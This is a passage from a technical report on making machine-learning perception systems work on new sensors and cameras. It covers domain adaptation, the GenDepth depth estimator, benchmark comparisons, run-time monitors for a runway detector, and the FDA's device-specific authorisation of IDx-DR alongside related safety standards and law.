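Another method trains the model so that its internal features look the same for every device. A second network, called a *discriminator*, is trained to identify the device from those features, while the model is trained to make it fail. The developer needs images from both devices but labels from only one. The method aims to reduce the divergence between the two sensors, which is one term in Ben-David and colleagues' bound. Another term, the joint error, can grow if the model discards information it needs for the task.

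That can happen when the devices record different proportions of each label. Suppose that 80% of the people scanned on device 1 are ill, but only 20% on device 2. If the features have the same distribution on both devices, the model must label the same share of people ill on each. Call this share $r$. Its error rate is then at least $|0.8-r|$ on device 1 and at least $|r-0.2|$ on device 2, so

$$\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2 \ge |0.8-r|+|r-0.2| \ge 0.6.$$

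The model therefore gets at least 30% of cases wrong on average across the two devices, however good the images are. Balancing the groups avoids this, but a developer without labels from the new device can't check the balance.

A discriminator's failure to identify the device also doesn't prove that the features contain no device information. A stronger discriminator might still find it, as Bender and colleagues' network did in cleaned photoacoustic images.

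### GenDepth

GenDepth, a depth-estimation system by Koledić and colleagues, combines several of these methods. It trains on 45,200 real KITTI images from one fixed camera setup. These images have no distance labels, so the training signal comes from the left and right cameras of a stereo pair. GenDepth also trains on synthetic images from CARLA, which have exact distances and a different random camera for each image. These cameras are 1.0 to 2.2 m high and tilt from −10 to +5 degrees. The goal is to estimate distances in real images from cameras other than KITTI's.

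Every real image in this dataset comes from the same camera, so environment and camera vary together. A network can therefore learn to recognise real images and assume KITTI's camera geometry for all of them. GenDepth uses two measures to counter this.

One method gives the network the camera's calibration as a map. For each pixel, the map shows the distance at which the line of sight would meet a flat road. For a level camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, mounted 1.5 m above the road, a pixel 50 rows below the image centre gets the value 30 m. At a height of 1.2 m, the same pixel gets 24 m. The network can still use an object's vertical position to judge distance, but it no longer has to memorise one camera's geometry.

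GenDepth also uses a discriminator to make features from simulated and real images similar, so that the network can't easily use the differences between them as a cue for KITTI's camera. The map, which carries the camera information, is given to the network only after this step, because the discriminator would otherwise train the network to discard that information too.

The team trained versions with and without each measure and tested them on DDAD, which supplied no training data.

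| Training images | Road-distance map | Discriminator | Average error on DDAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | No | No | 40.0% |
| KITTI | No | No | 31.0% |
| CARLA and KITTI | No | No | 27.6% |
| CARLA | Yes | No | 18.2% |
| CARLA and KITTI | Yes | No | 26.6% |
| CARLA and KITTI | No | Yes | 24.9% |
| CARLA and KITTI | Yes | Yes | 12.5% |

With the map but no discriminator, adding real images raised the network's error from 18.2% to 26.6%. Koledić and colleagues believe the network recognised the DDAD images as real and processed them as if KITTI's camera had taken them, without using the map. This is the same kind of failure as in the snow example. Using the map and the discriminator together more than halved the error of the plain mixture. Matching the contrast of simulated and real features reduced the error slightly further, to 12.1%.

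GenDepth's error of 12.1% is about 3.6 m at a distance of 30 m. PackNet-SfM, a network trained on DDAD images with measured distances, had an error of 8.0%, so GenDepth doesn't fully replace data from the operational camera. On three other collections of street images, GenDepth's errors were between 13.5% and 17.5%.

The cameras in all these tests had settings within the range simulated in CARLA, and most of the scenes were in good weather. GenDepth also depends on correct calibration. When the team added random errors to the calibration values, the distance errors rose roughly in proportion. Developers who use this method therefore have to check every vehicle's calibration throughout its service life. Steep slopes caused large errors because the map assumes a flat road.

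### Do specialised methods beat ordinary training?

Researchers call the general problem *domain generalisation*, which means training a model on several sources so that it works on a new one without using any data from it. Until 2020, teams often compared their methods with weak versions of ordinary training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran a fairer comparison of ordinary training and eight specialised methods on seven image collections. Each collection has several groups of images, such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained on all the groups but one and tested on the one left out. They repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

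When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose each method's settings using validation images from the training groups, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy and the specialised methods scored between 65.5% and 67.2%. Whichever way they chose the settings, no method beat ordinary training by more than one point. Their ordinary training was careful, with a large pretrained network, strong augmentation and a search for good settings. They note that older methods might also improve with the same care, and they don't claim that better methods are impossible.

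Most of the collections tested have little to do with sensors. The closest, Terra Incognita, contains photographs from wildlife cameras at different locations. Ordinary training scored 47.2% there and the best specialised method 49.3%, with a standard error of 1.4 points. Several of the methods need at least two sources because they work by finding what the sources have in common. A team with one sensor can't use them unless it first simulates data from others.

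Settings are hard to choose without data from the new source. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using labelled images from the test group, average accuracy rose by about 2 points. They don't consider this a valid comparison, but Qiu and colleagues chose their settings in a similar way.

More recent results are broadly similar. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran some earlier methods on Terra Incognita. One of them, IB-ERM, had a published accuracy of 56.4%, about 10 points above the published figure for ordinary training. In the rerun, IB-ERM scored 50.3% and ordinary training scored 49.0%.

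*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) tested such methods on data from phones' motion sensors. None of the alternative training objectives was significantly better than ordinary training, and several were significantly worse in one of the two test settings. The best alternative gained 0.8 points on average, which could be due to chance. In Qiu and colleagues' radar and camera experiments, the four general methods changed scores by −1.0 to +1.7 points. Their own method gained 4.4 to 5.6 points, which would be an exception if another team could repeat it without using the new collection to choose the settings.

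### Large pretrained models

Replacing the starting network has helped more than changing the training method on some tests. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) trained simple classifiers on features from CLIP, the encoder trained on captioned pictures. Two of these classifiers averaged 95.0% and 96.7% accuracy on the collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, compared with 85.7% for ordinary training in 2020. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) describes a similar change in image segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a class. Researchers used to look for general features in their own training data, but now try to preserve the ones a pretrained model already has.

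But a high score on cartoons doesn't show that a model can cope with a new camera. CLIP may also have seen similar images during pretraining. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that such overlap often undermines these tests, and finds that existing ways of fine-tuning CLIP do much worse on harder unseen data. It also warns that forcing a pretrained model to produce the same features for every source can destroy useful knowledge.

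Direct evidence on whether pretrained models reduce dependence on one sensor is mixed. Changing the scanner used for the training images made classifiers built on some pathology foundation models less accurate, but not those built on others, and the outputs of encoders such as CLIP contain traces of the camera. So a large pretrained model is a sensible starting point, but its size and scores on other tasks don't show whether it will work with a particular new sensor.

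### Training on a few labelled samples

The most direct way to prepare a model for a new sensor is *fine-tuning*, which means labelling some of the sensor's images and continuing to train the model on them. De Fauw and colleagues fixed their eye system for a second scanner type in much the same way. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that the easiest way to classify cartoons would be to collect a small labelled set of them.

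Qiu and colleagues measured how the benefit grows with the number of labels. They trained on the old and new images together from the start instead of fine-tuning a finished model. Adding 10% of the new collection's labelled training data raised scores by about 3 points, 20% by 5 to 6, and 30% by 7 to 8. With 30% and the learned alterations, the detectors still scored 3 to 11 points lower than those trained on the new collection.

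The model can also learn false associations from a small sample. If all the new images show sunny days, it may associate the new camera with sunshine. It may also get worse on the old sensor, which matters in a fleet that uses both sensors, so developers should retest the model on each.

Labels used for training can't also be used for testing. A team with 200 labelled images might train on 100 and test on the other 100. If the model gets five of the test images wrong, its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%.

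### Adapting without labels during operation

Some methods adjust the model to the images it receives in use. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz thought this promising because developers can't know in advance what will change. DUA and Tent, the two methods from the satellite experiments, do this by updating the averages and spreads of values inside the network. They need only unlabelled images from the new sensor, but neither was accurate enough for the mission.

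A model that updates itself during operation is hard to approve for safety-critical use because the vehicle ends up running a different version from the one the developer tested. Without labels, the vehicle also can't measure whether an update has helped, and DUA made one of the satellite detectors less accurate.

An update can go wrong even when the camera is working normally, because it can correct for a change in the scene as if it were a change in the sensor. Suppose that one internal signal averages 10 with a spread of 2 in the training data, and the network reports a person when the signal is more than 1 spread above the average. A pedestrian produces a value of 14, which is 2 spreads above the average, so the network reports them. After an hour in a crowded street, the updated average is 13 and the spread is still 2. The same pedestrian is now only 0.5 spreads above the average, so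 the network misses them.

Two cars that leave the factory with identical software can behave differently a week later because they have driven on different roads. A test of one then no longer shows how the other will behave. After an accident, investigators would need the network's exact state at the time of the accident to reproduce its decision.

Developers can avoid much of this by adapting the model before release. They collect unlabelled images from the new sensor, update the model once and freeze it, then test it on labelled images as they would any other new version. The frozen model can't adjust to later changes, such as an ageing lens. If the model has to keep adjusting, developers could limit how far each value it updates can move and test the model at those limits. But a network has many such values, and testing each one separately could miss a harmful combination.

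### What each method needs from the new sensor

| Method | Needed from the new sensor | What a test on the new sensor still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Training on several sensors | Nothing | Whether the new sensor is similar enough to those in training |
| Simulating other sensors | Nothing, but a data sheet helps | Whether the simulation left out an important difference |
| Converting images to a standard form | Calibration, or sample images for most learned converters | Whether the conversion removed or invented details |
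| Giving the model the calibration | Accurate calibration of each unit | Whether the model uses it correctly in real scenes |
| Hiding the device from the model | Unlabelled images | Whether the model lost information it needs |
| Starting from a pretrained model | Nothing | Whether this model is sensitive to this sensor |
| Training on a few labelled samples | Labelled images | Accuracy in conditions missing from the small sample |
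| Adapting during operation | Unlabelled images during use | Whether updates help, and how far they can go wrong |

All of these methods still require a test on the new sensor, because each relies on an assumption about that sensor that only labelled images from it can check. Once a model has trained on a device's images, testing it on further images from that device is a matched test, which is enough if the model will run only on that device. If the model also has to work on other devices, the developer needs a held-out-device test and should set a device aside for it before trying any of these methods. If the developer uses that device to choose between methods or settings, the final test will need a different one.

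## What may be claimed for a system tested on one sensor?

A developer whose test images all come from one camera can still make a useful safety claim if it covers only that camera and its acquisition chain. The claim is part of a *safety case*, a documented, evidence-based argument that a system is safe for a stated use in stated conditions.

### Two claims for a runway camera

Suppose that a company has tested a runway detector with one camera model on one type of aircraft. Its sales department might write:

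> The detector finds the runway in 99% of images and works with any high-definition camera in good weather.

Its safety engineers might write this instead (the details are invented):

> Detector version 4.2 met its accuracy requirement on all 600 test approaches, which were to 40 airports absent from its training data. The company flew these approaches on six aircraft of type T, each with its own unit of camera model C (lens L, firmware 3.1), fixed to the nose within 0.2 degrees of the design angle. The aircraft ran onboard software version 1.8 and used 1920 × 1080 colour frames at 30 per second. The tests covered distances from 6,000 to 280 metres from runways with standard markings, in clear daylight. If future approaches resemble these, the failure rate is below 0.5% per approach with 95% confidence. The company has not tested other camera models, firmware versions or mountings, cameras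 more than two years old, dirty lenses, rain or darkness. A change to the camera, lens, firmware, mounting, onboard software or detector suspends this claim until the company repeats the relevant tests.

The first claim covers cameras that the company has never tried. "High-definition" describes only the number of pixels, so it includes both cameras with a 65-degree field of view and cameras with a 108-degree one. A detector that learned to estimate distances with one could misjudge them with the other. The 99% figure is also hard to interpret because thousands of images may come from a handful of approaches.

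The second claim gives an airline enough detail to check whether its own aircraft qualify. It also shows that the evidence comes from only six units. Even if the company had picked them at random, the test would show with 95% confidence only that no more than 39% of all units would fail. An airline could reasonably ask the company to check every unit before delivery.

A sound claim may still not be good enough for approval. Xwing allowed its runway detector one failure in 10,000 approaches, and a failure rate of 0.5% is 50 times that limit.

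The list of untested conditions is important because developers often have to use some data from elsewhere. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), a voluntary method from the University of York, explains how to handle such data in a safety case. Developers who follow it write requirements for their data, such as that the sensor's position must be representative of its position on the real vehicle. They must then justify every discrepancy between their data and those requirements. If they collected data on a similar system or reused an existing dataset, they are advised to record why the data are still valid.

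One of its examples is a team that records video on an experimental version of a vehicle. The team assumes that the experimental version's different driving dynamics don't affect how the video shows the distance to the car in front. Writing this assumption down lets a reviewer challenge it. If the experimental vehicle has softer suspension, for instance, its camera may tilt more under braking, and a tilt of one degree can change a distance estimate by half.

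Hawkins and colleagues don't set a limit on how different the two systems may be, so the reviewer has to judge whether the written argument is strong enough or the team needs new data.

### Which changes need which tests?

Repeating every test after every change would take so much work that developers would be tempted to put off useful updates. They can save effort by working out which part of the old evidence the change affects.

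| Change | Test that could restore the claim |
|---|---|
| Another unit of the same camera | Photograph a test chart and compare sharpness, colour and alignment with the tested units |
| New decoder or resizing code | Run the stored test images through the old and new code and compare the scores |
| New camera firmware | Record new labelled images, unless the stored files contain raw sensor readings that the new firmware can process |
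| New lens, mounting or window | Record new labelled approaches, because the old images show the old view |
| New camera model | Repeat the full test |
| Retrained detector | Run the whole test set again, and repeat any test on other devices |

The second and third rows both describe software updates, but the decoder works on stored files, while the firmware acts before the camera stores anything. Old test images can't show the effect of new firmware because the old firmware has already processed them.

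Salay and Czarnecki made an early proposal along these lines in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018). They reviewed the software requirements of ISO 26262, the main standard for malfunctions in vehicle electronics, and proposed new ones for machine learning. They list a camera that points in a different direction on the road than it did during data collection as a fault in the training procedure. To address this, they would require an analysis of how the developer controls differences between the training and operating environments. Their proposal is not part of ISO 26262.

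### Checking the camera and the image format

Software can enforce much of the claim at startup. It can read the camera's model, serial number and firmware version and compare them with an approved list. It can then check the calibration date, frame size, bit depth, colour order and frame rate, and keep the detector switched off if anything differs. These checks take little computing, and each one clearly passes or fails. Salay and Czarnecki note that ordinary range checks on inputs and outputs work as well for machine learning as for other software.

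Checking the camera's serial number and image format can't reveal that a mechanic has knocked it out of line, since both stay the same. The aircraft could instead compare the horizon in the image with the angle from its motion sensors. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a tilt of one degree moves the horizon by about 17 pixels, which is easy to measure in clear weather.

The model's own output is harder to check. Salay and Czarnecki suggest plausibility checks based on known facts, such as that pedestrians are less than 8 feet (2.4 m) tall. These checks can catch gross errors. But if a wrong focal length makes a pedestrian 30 m away appear to be 20 m away, a height calculated with the same focal length will still look normal. An independent measurement, such as satellite positioning on an aircraft or lidar on a car, would reveal the error.

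### Monitors for unfamiliar images

Some changes can't be listed in advance, so developers also use *run-time monitors*, programs that watch a model in operation and reject inputs or outputs that look unsafe. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) sorted these monitors into three types and tested one of each on a runway detector they had trained on synthetic images from the LARD dataset.

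| Monitor | What it examines | When it rejects an image in this study |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain (ODD) | Aircraft position and attitude, from other sensors | The aircraft is outside the stated approach path |
| Out-of-distribution (OOD) | The image, before the detector processes it | Brightness, colour saturation, amount of edges or entropy (a measure of variety in pixel values) is extreme compared with the training images |
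| Out-of-model-scope (OMS) | Values inside the detector | They fall outside the ranges seen for correct detections in training |

The monitors run in this order, and an image has to pass all three. The ODD monitor enforces only the geometric part of the ODD because LARD has no records of weather or lighting. Its limits include a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll of at most 10 degrees, and none of them concerns the camera.

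The team first used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. They counted an image as wrong if the detector missed the runway, marked something else, or drew a box that matched the runway too loosely. This happened in 20.2% of the images. Dario and colleagues report their results as shares of all images, from which one can calculate these percentages:

| Monitors in use | Wrong images rejected | Correct images rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
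|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught about half of the errors, and each type caught some that the others missed. But they rejected 39% of the good images. Among the images they accepted, the error rate fell by only 2.5 percentage points. The OOD monitor was hardly better at finding errors than a monitor that rejected a fifth of the images at random.

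The comparison is a little unfair to the ODD monitor, which is supposed to reject images from outside the approach path even when the detector gets them right. The OOD monitor is also deliberately simple. Dario and colleagues themselves conclude that the monitors reject too many images for use in a safety-critical system.

In a second experiment, they altered the same images to imitate bad weather and faulty hardware, at three levels of severity. The table shows five of the fifteen results.

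| Alteration | Detector's error rate | Wrong images rejected by OOD | Correct images rejected by OOD | Wrong images rejected by OMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild fog | 24% | 37% | 41% | 21% |
| Mild noise | 32% | 100% | Over 99% | 12% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% |
| Medium defocus blur | 42% | 100% | 100% | 22% |
| Severe noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% |

With mild noise, the detector was still correct about two thirds of the time, but the out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor rejected almost every image. Rejecting that many images is safe if a pilot can take over, but it makes the system useless.

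Frosted blur is more worrying because, at the medium level, it nearly doubled the detector's error rate while the share of images the OOD monitor rejected stayed at about 19%. A lens or window that blurred images similarly could therefore make the detector much worse without causing the monitor to reject more images.

The OMS monitor was the most selective on unaltered images, but it missed most errors on altered ones. With severe noise, it caught only 6% of errors. The monitor depends on the detector's internal values, which the noise also disturbs.

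### A monitor needs its own test on a new camera

Dario and colleagues did not test a second camera. They left out LARD's real landing footage because they had trained the detector only on synthetic images. The experiment therefore shows how the monitors respond to certain alterations of images from one source, and the monitors' error rates on a real camera are unknown.

There is little reason to expect those rates to stay the same, because the limits come from the training images. Suppose brightness across the training images is normally distributed, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. A monitor that rejects the brightest 1% then has its limit at about 123. If a new camera's images are 15 units brighter on average, the monitor rejects about 20% of them, even if the detector handles them perfectly.

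The monitor can also accept images it should reject. A camera with a longer lens may produce images with much the same brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges. The monitor would accept all of them, although the detector might place the runway at the wrong distance in every one.

Engineers can use unlabelled images from the new camera to set new limits, which brings the share of rejected images back to what they intended. They still need labelled images to find out whether the monitor rejects the right ones. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), a review of this field, makes the same point more generally. A monitor can detect errors from one cause well and errors from another poorly, so developers have to test it on every cause that the safety analysis identifies.

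A monitor can't replace a test on the new camera, but it can limit the damage if conditions change after the test. How much it helps depends on what the system does after an alarm. The software can wait for the next frame if one frame in a video is bad, but if the camera itself is wrong, every frame is affected and the system has to hand over to a pilot or another sensor.

### An authorisation tied to one retinal camera

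In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, authorised IDx-DR on a narrow claim of this kind. The software examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy and tells a clinic whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist. It is for use only with the Topcon NW400 camera, according to the FDA's decision summary, which the medical-software firm Innolitics has copied on its website as *IDx-DR*. The summary lists the software version as 2.0.0.

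The software needs images of at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. Many cameras can provide these, but the FDA limited the authorisation to the camera used in the clinical trial.

In that trial, 900 people with diabetes enrolled at ten primary care clinics, and 819 had results that the researchers could fully analyse. The software detected 173 of the 198 people with more than mild retinopathy (87.4%) and cleared 556 of the 621 others (89.5%). Specialists decided who was ill by examining more detailed pictures that a professional photographer had taken with a different camera.

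A smaller study checked whether the result depended on the camera unit or its operator. Three operators used two NW400 units to photograph 24 people ten times each. The software accepted 235 of the 240 sets of images. It gave the same answer every time for 23 people, and for the other, one answer in ten differed.

This is good evidence that the answer is repeatable, but it comes from only two units, and a repeatable answer can still be wrong. The main trial helps a little, since its ten clinics presumably used several units and the researchers found no significant differences in accuracy between clinics. But with about 20 ill participants per clinic, they could have detected only large differences.

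The requirements behind this authorisation are now US law for all software of the same type. As eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices*, a continuously updated but unofficial online edition of the regulations, sets out, the manufacturer has to:

- describe how the camera's characteristics are likely to affect performance, and give minimum specifications;
- provide clinical data on how much results vary with the user and the camera;
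- write a protocol that defines which technical changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

The restriction to a single named camera is in the authorisation for IDx-DR, not in the regulation. A manufacturer with good evidence from three cameras could ask for an authorisation that covers all three.

For some radiology software, another rule in the eCFR requires enough test cases from important subgroups, including those defined by how the images were acquired. The manufacturer must be able to give performance figures and confidence intervals for each subgroup on the intended imaging equipment, so one average over several scanners would not be enough.

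### Adding a camera after approval

IDx-DR's protocol determines when a change is large enough to need a new 510(k), an application in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In a *predetermined change control plan*, which is part of the original application, the manufacturer describes future changes and the tests that each must pass. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

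The eCFR's definition of one class of radiology software includes such a plan. These plans could naturally cover additional hardware. In a 2019 discussion paper on changes to medical AI, the FDA cited adding support for CT scanners from other manufacturers as an example of a change in a system's inputs.

A plan removes the need for another application, but the test is still required. For a second retinal camera, the plan would have to specify the camera or its essential characteristics, the number of patients in the test, and the lowest acceptable accuracy. A promise to support "similar cameras" would have the same weakness as the claim about high-definition cameras.

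### Law, guidance and voluntary standards

Outside medicine, most documents on AI data are guidance or voluntary standards. A company can legally ignore a voluntary standard unless a regulator or a contract requires it, but following a recognised standard is often the easiest way to convince a regulator.

**Aviation.** EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning is not legally binding. According to Dario and colleagues, it recommends that training data represent the ODD and stresses the need to detect unfamiliar input. EASA's detailed specifications are only a proposal, and ED-324/ARP6983 was still a draft at last report. An aircraft developer therefore can't yet point to a finished standard for machine learning and has to agree with the regulator on what evidence is enough.

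**Road vehicles.** Three documents from the standards body ISO cover different parts of the subject, and all are voluntary in themselves. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a camera that stops working. ISO 21448 covers hazards from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough, which would include a detector that misjudges distances with an intact but unfamiliar camera. Abrecht and colleagues point out that it also requires manufacturers to monitor vehicles in the field for new risks. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with AI in vehicles. While it was still in preparation, Abrecht and colleagues wrote that their list of safety concerns, which includes domain mismatch, had helped to inspire it.

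The EU AI Act is binding law. For high-risk systems, Article 10 requires training, validation and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The data must also reflect the particular setting in which the system will operate, as far as that purpose requires. The article doesn't mention cameras, but a developer with only images from a camera other than the system's own would struggle to show that they were representative.

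These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amending law has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 10 does not apply directly to aircraft and cars, which have their own safety laws, but EU lawmakers have to take the article's requirements into account when they write AI rules under those laws.

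| Document | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| US rules for retinal and radiology software | Binding |
| FDA authorisation of IDx-DR | Binding, for this product |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Binding law, but the high-risk duties start in 2027 and 2028 |
| EASA machine-learning guidance | Guidance |
| EASA detailed specifications | Proposal |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft of a voluntary standard, according to the latest annual report |
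| ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary |
| Dataset Definition Standard | Voluntary, from a research project |
| AMLAS | Voluntary |

### Is approval for one device worth its cost?

When a system is approved for a named camera, a clinic knows which camera to buy, and the published accuracy comes from that camera. Approval that doesn't name a device can be dangerous. When De Fauw and colleagues first tried their eye system on a second type of scanner, it gave the wrong referral for nearly half of the patients.

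Restricting the software to one camera disadvantages clinics that own a different one, and their patients. An FDA official quoted in Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy* said that about half of patients with diabetes don't see an eye doctor every year. Software in an ordinary doctor's office could reach some of them, but only if the office has the right camera. According to Innolitics, the NW400 was still the permitted camera when the FDA cleared a new version of IDx-DR in June 2021, and a competing product from AEye Health, cleared in November 2022, was also for the NW400. An office with another camera could use neither product under those clearances.

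Repeated review also takes time. IDx-DR v2.3 needed its own application to the FDA, which took 269 days. The FDA may have spent some of that time waiting for the company, since regulators often send questions and wait for answers. A new application doesn't always require a new trial. For the 2021 version, the company tested whether untrained staff could use the new screens and relied on the original trial for evidence of accuracy.

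The manufacturer could use a similar shortcut for a second camera by photographing the same people with both cameras and counting how often the software's answer changes. Because the answer is either "refer" or "don't refer", the accuracy on the two cameras can't differ by more than the share of people whose answer changes. If the answer stayed the same for all of 150 people with the disease, the detection rate on the new camera would be at most 2 percentage points lower, with 95% confidence. The manufacturer would need a separate group of healthy people to check for false alarms. This would still require a study, but a much smaller one than a new trial with 900 participants.

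An aircraft developer could do the same by flying the old and new cameras side by side. It would need far more approaches, because a limit of one failure in 10,000 allows almost no changed answers. But waiting for that evidence usually does less harm in aviation than in eye screening, because a crew can land without the detector, while a patient whose clinic has the wrong camera may not be screened at all.
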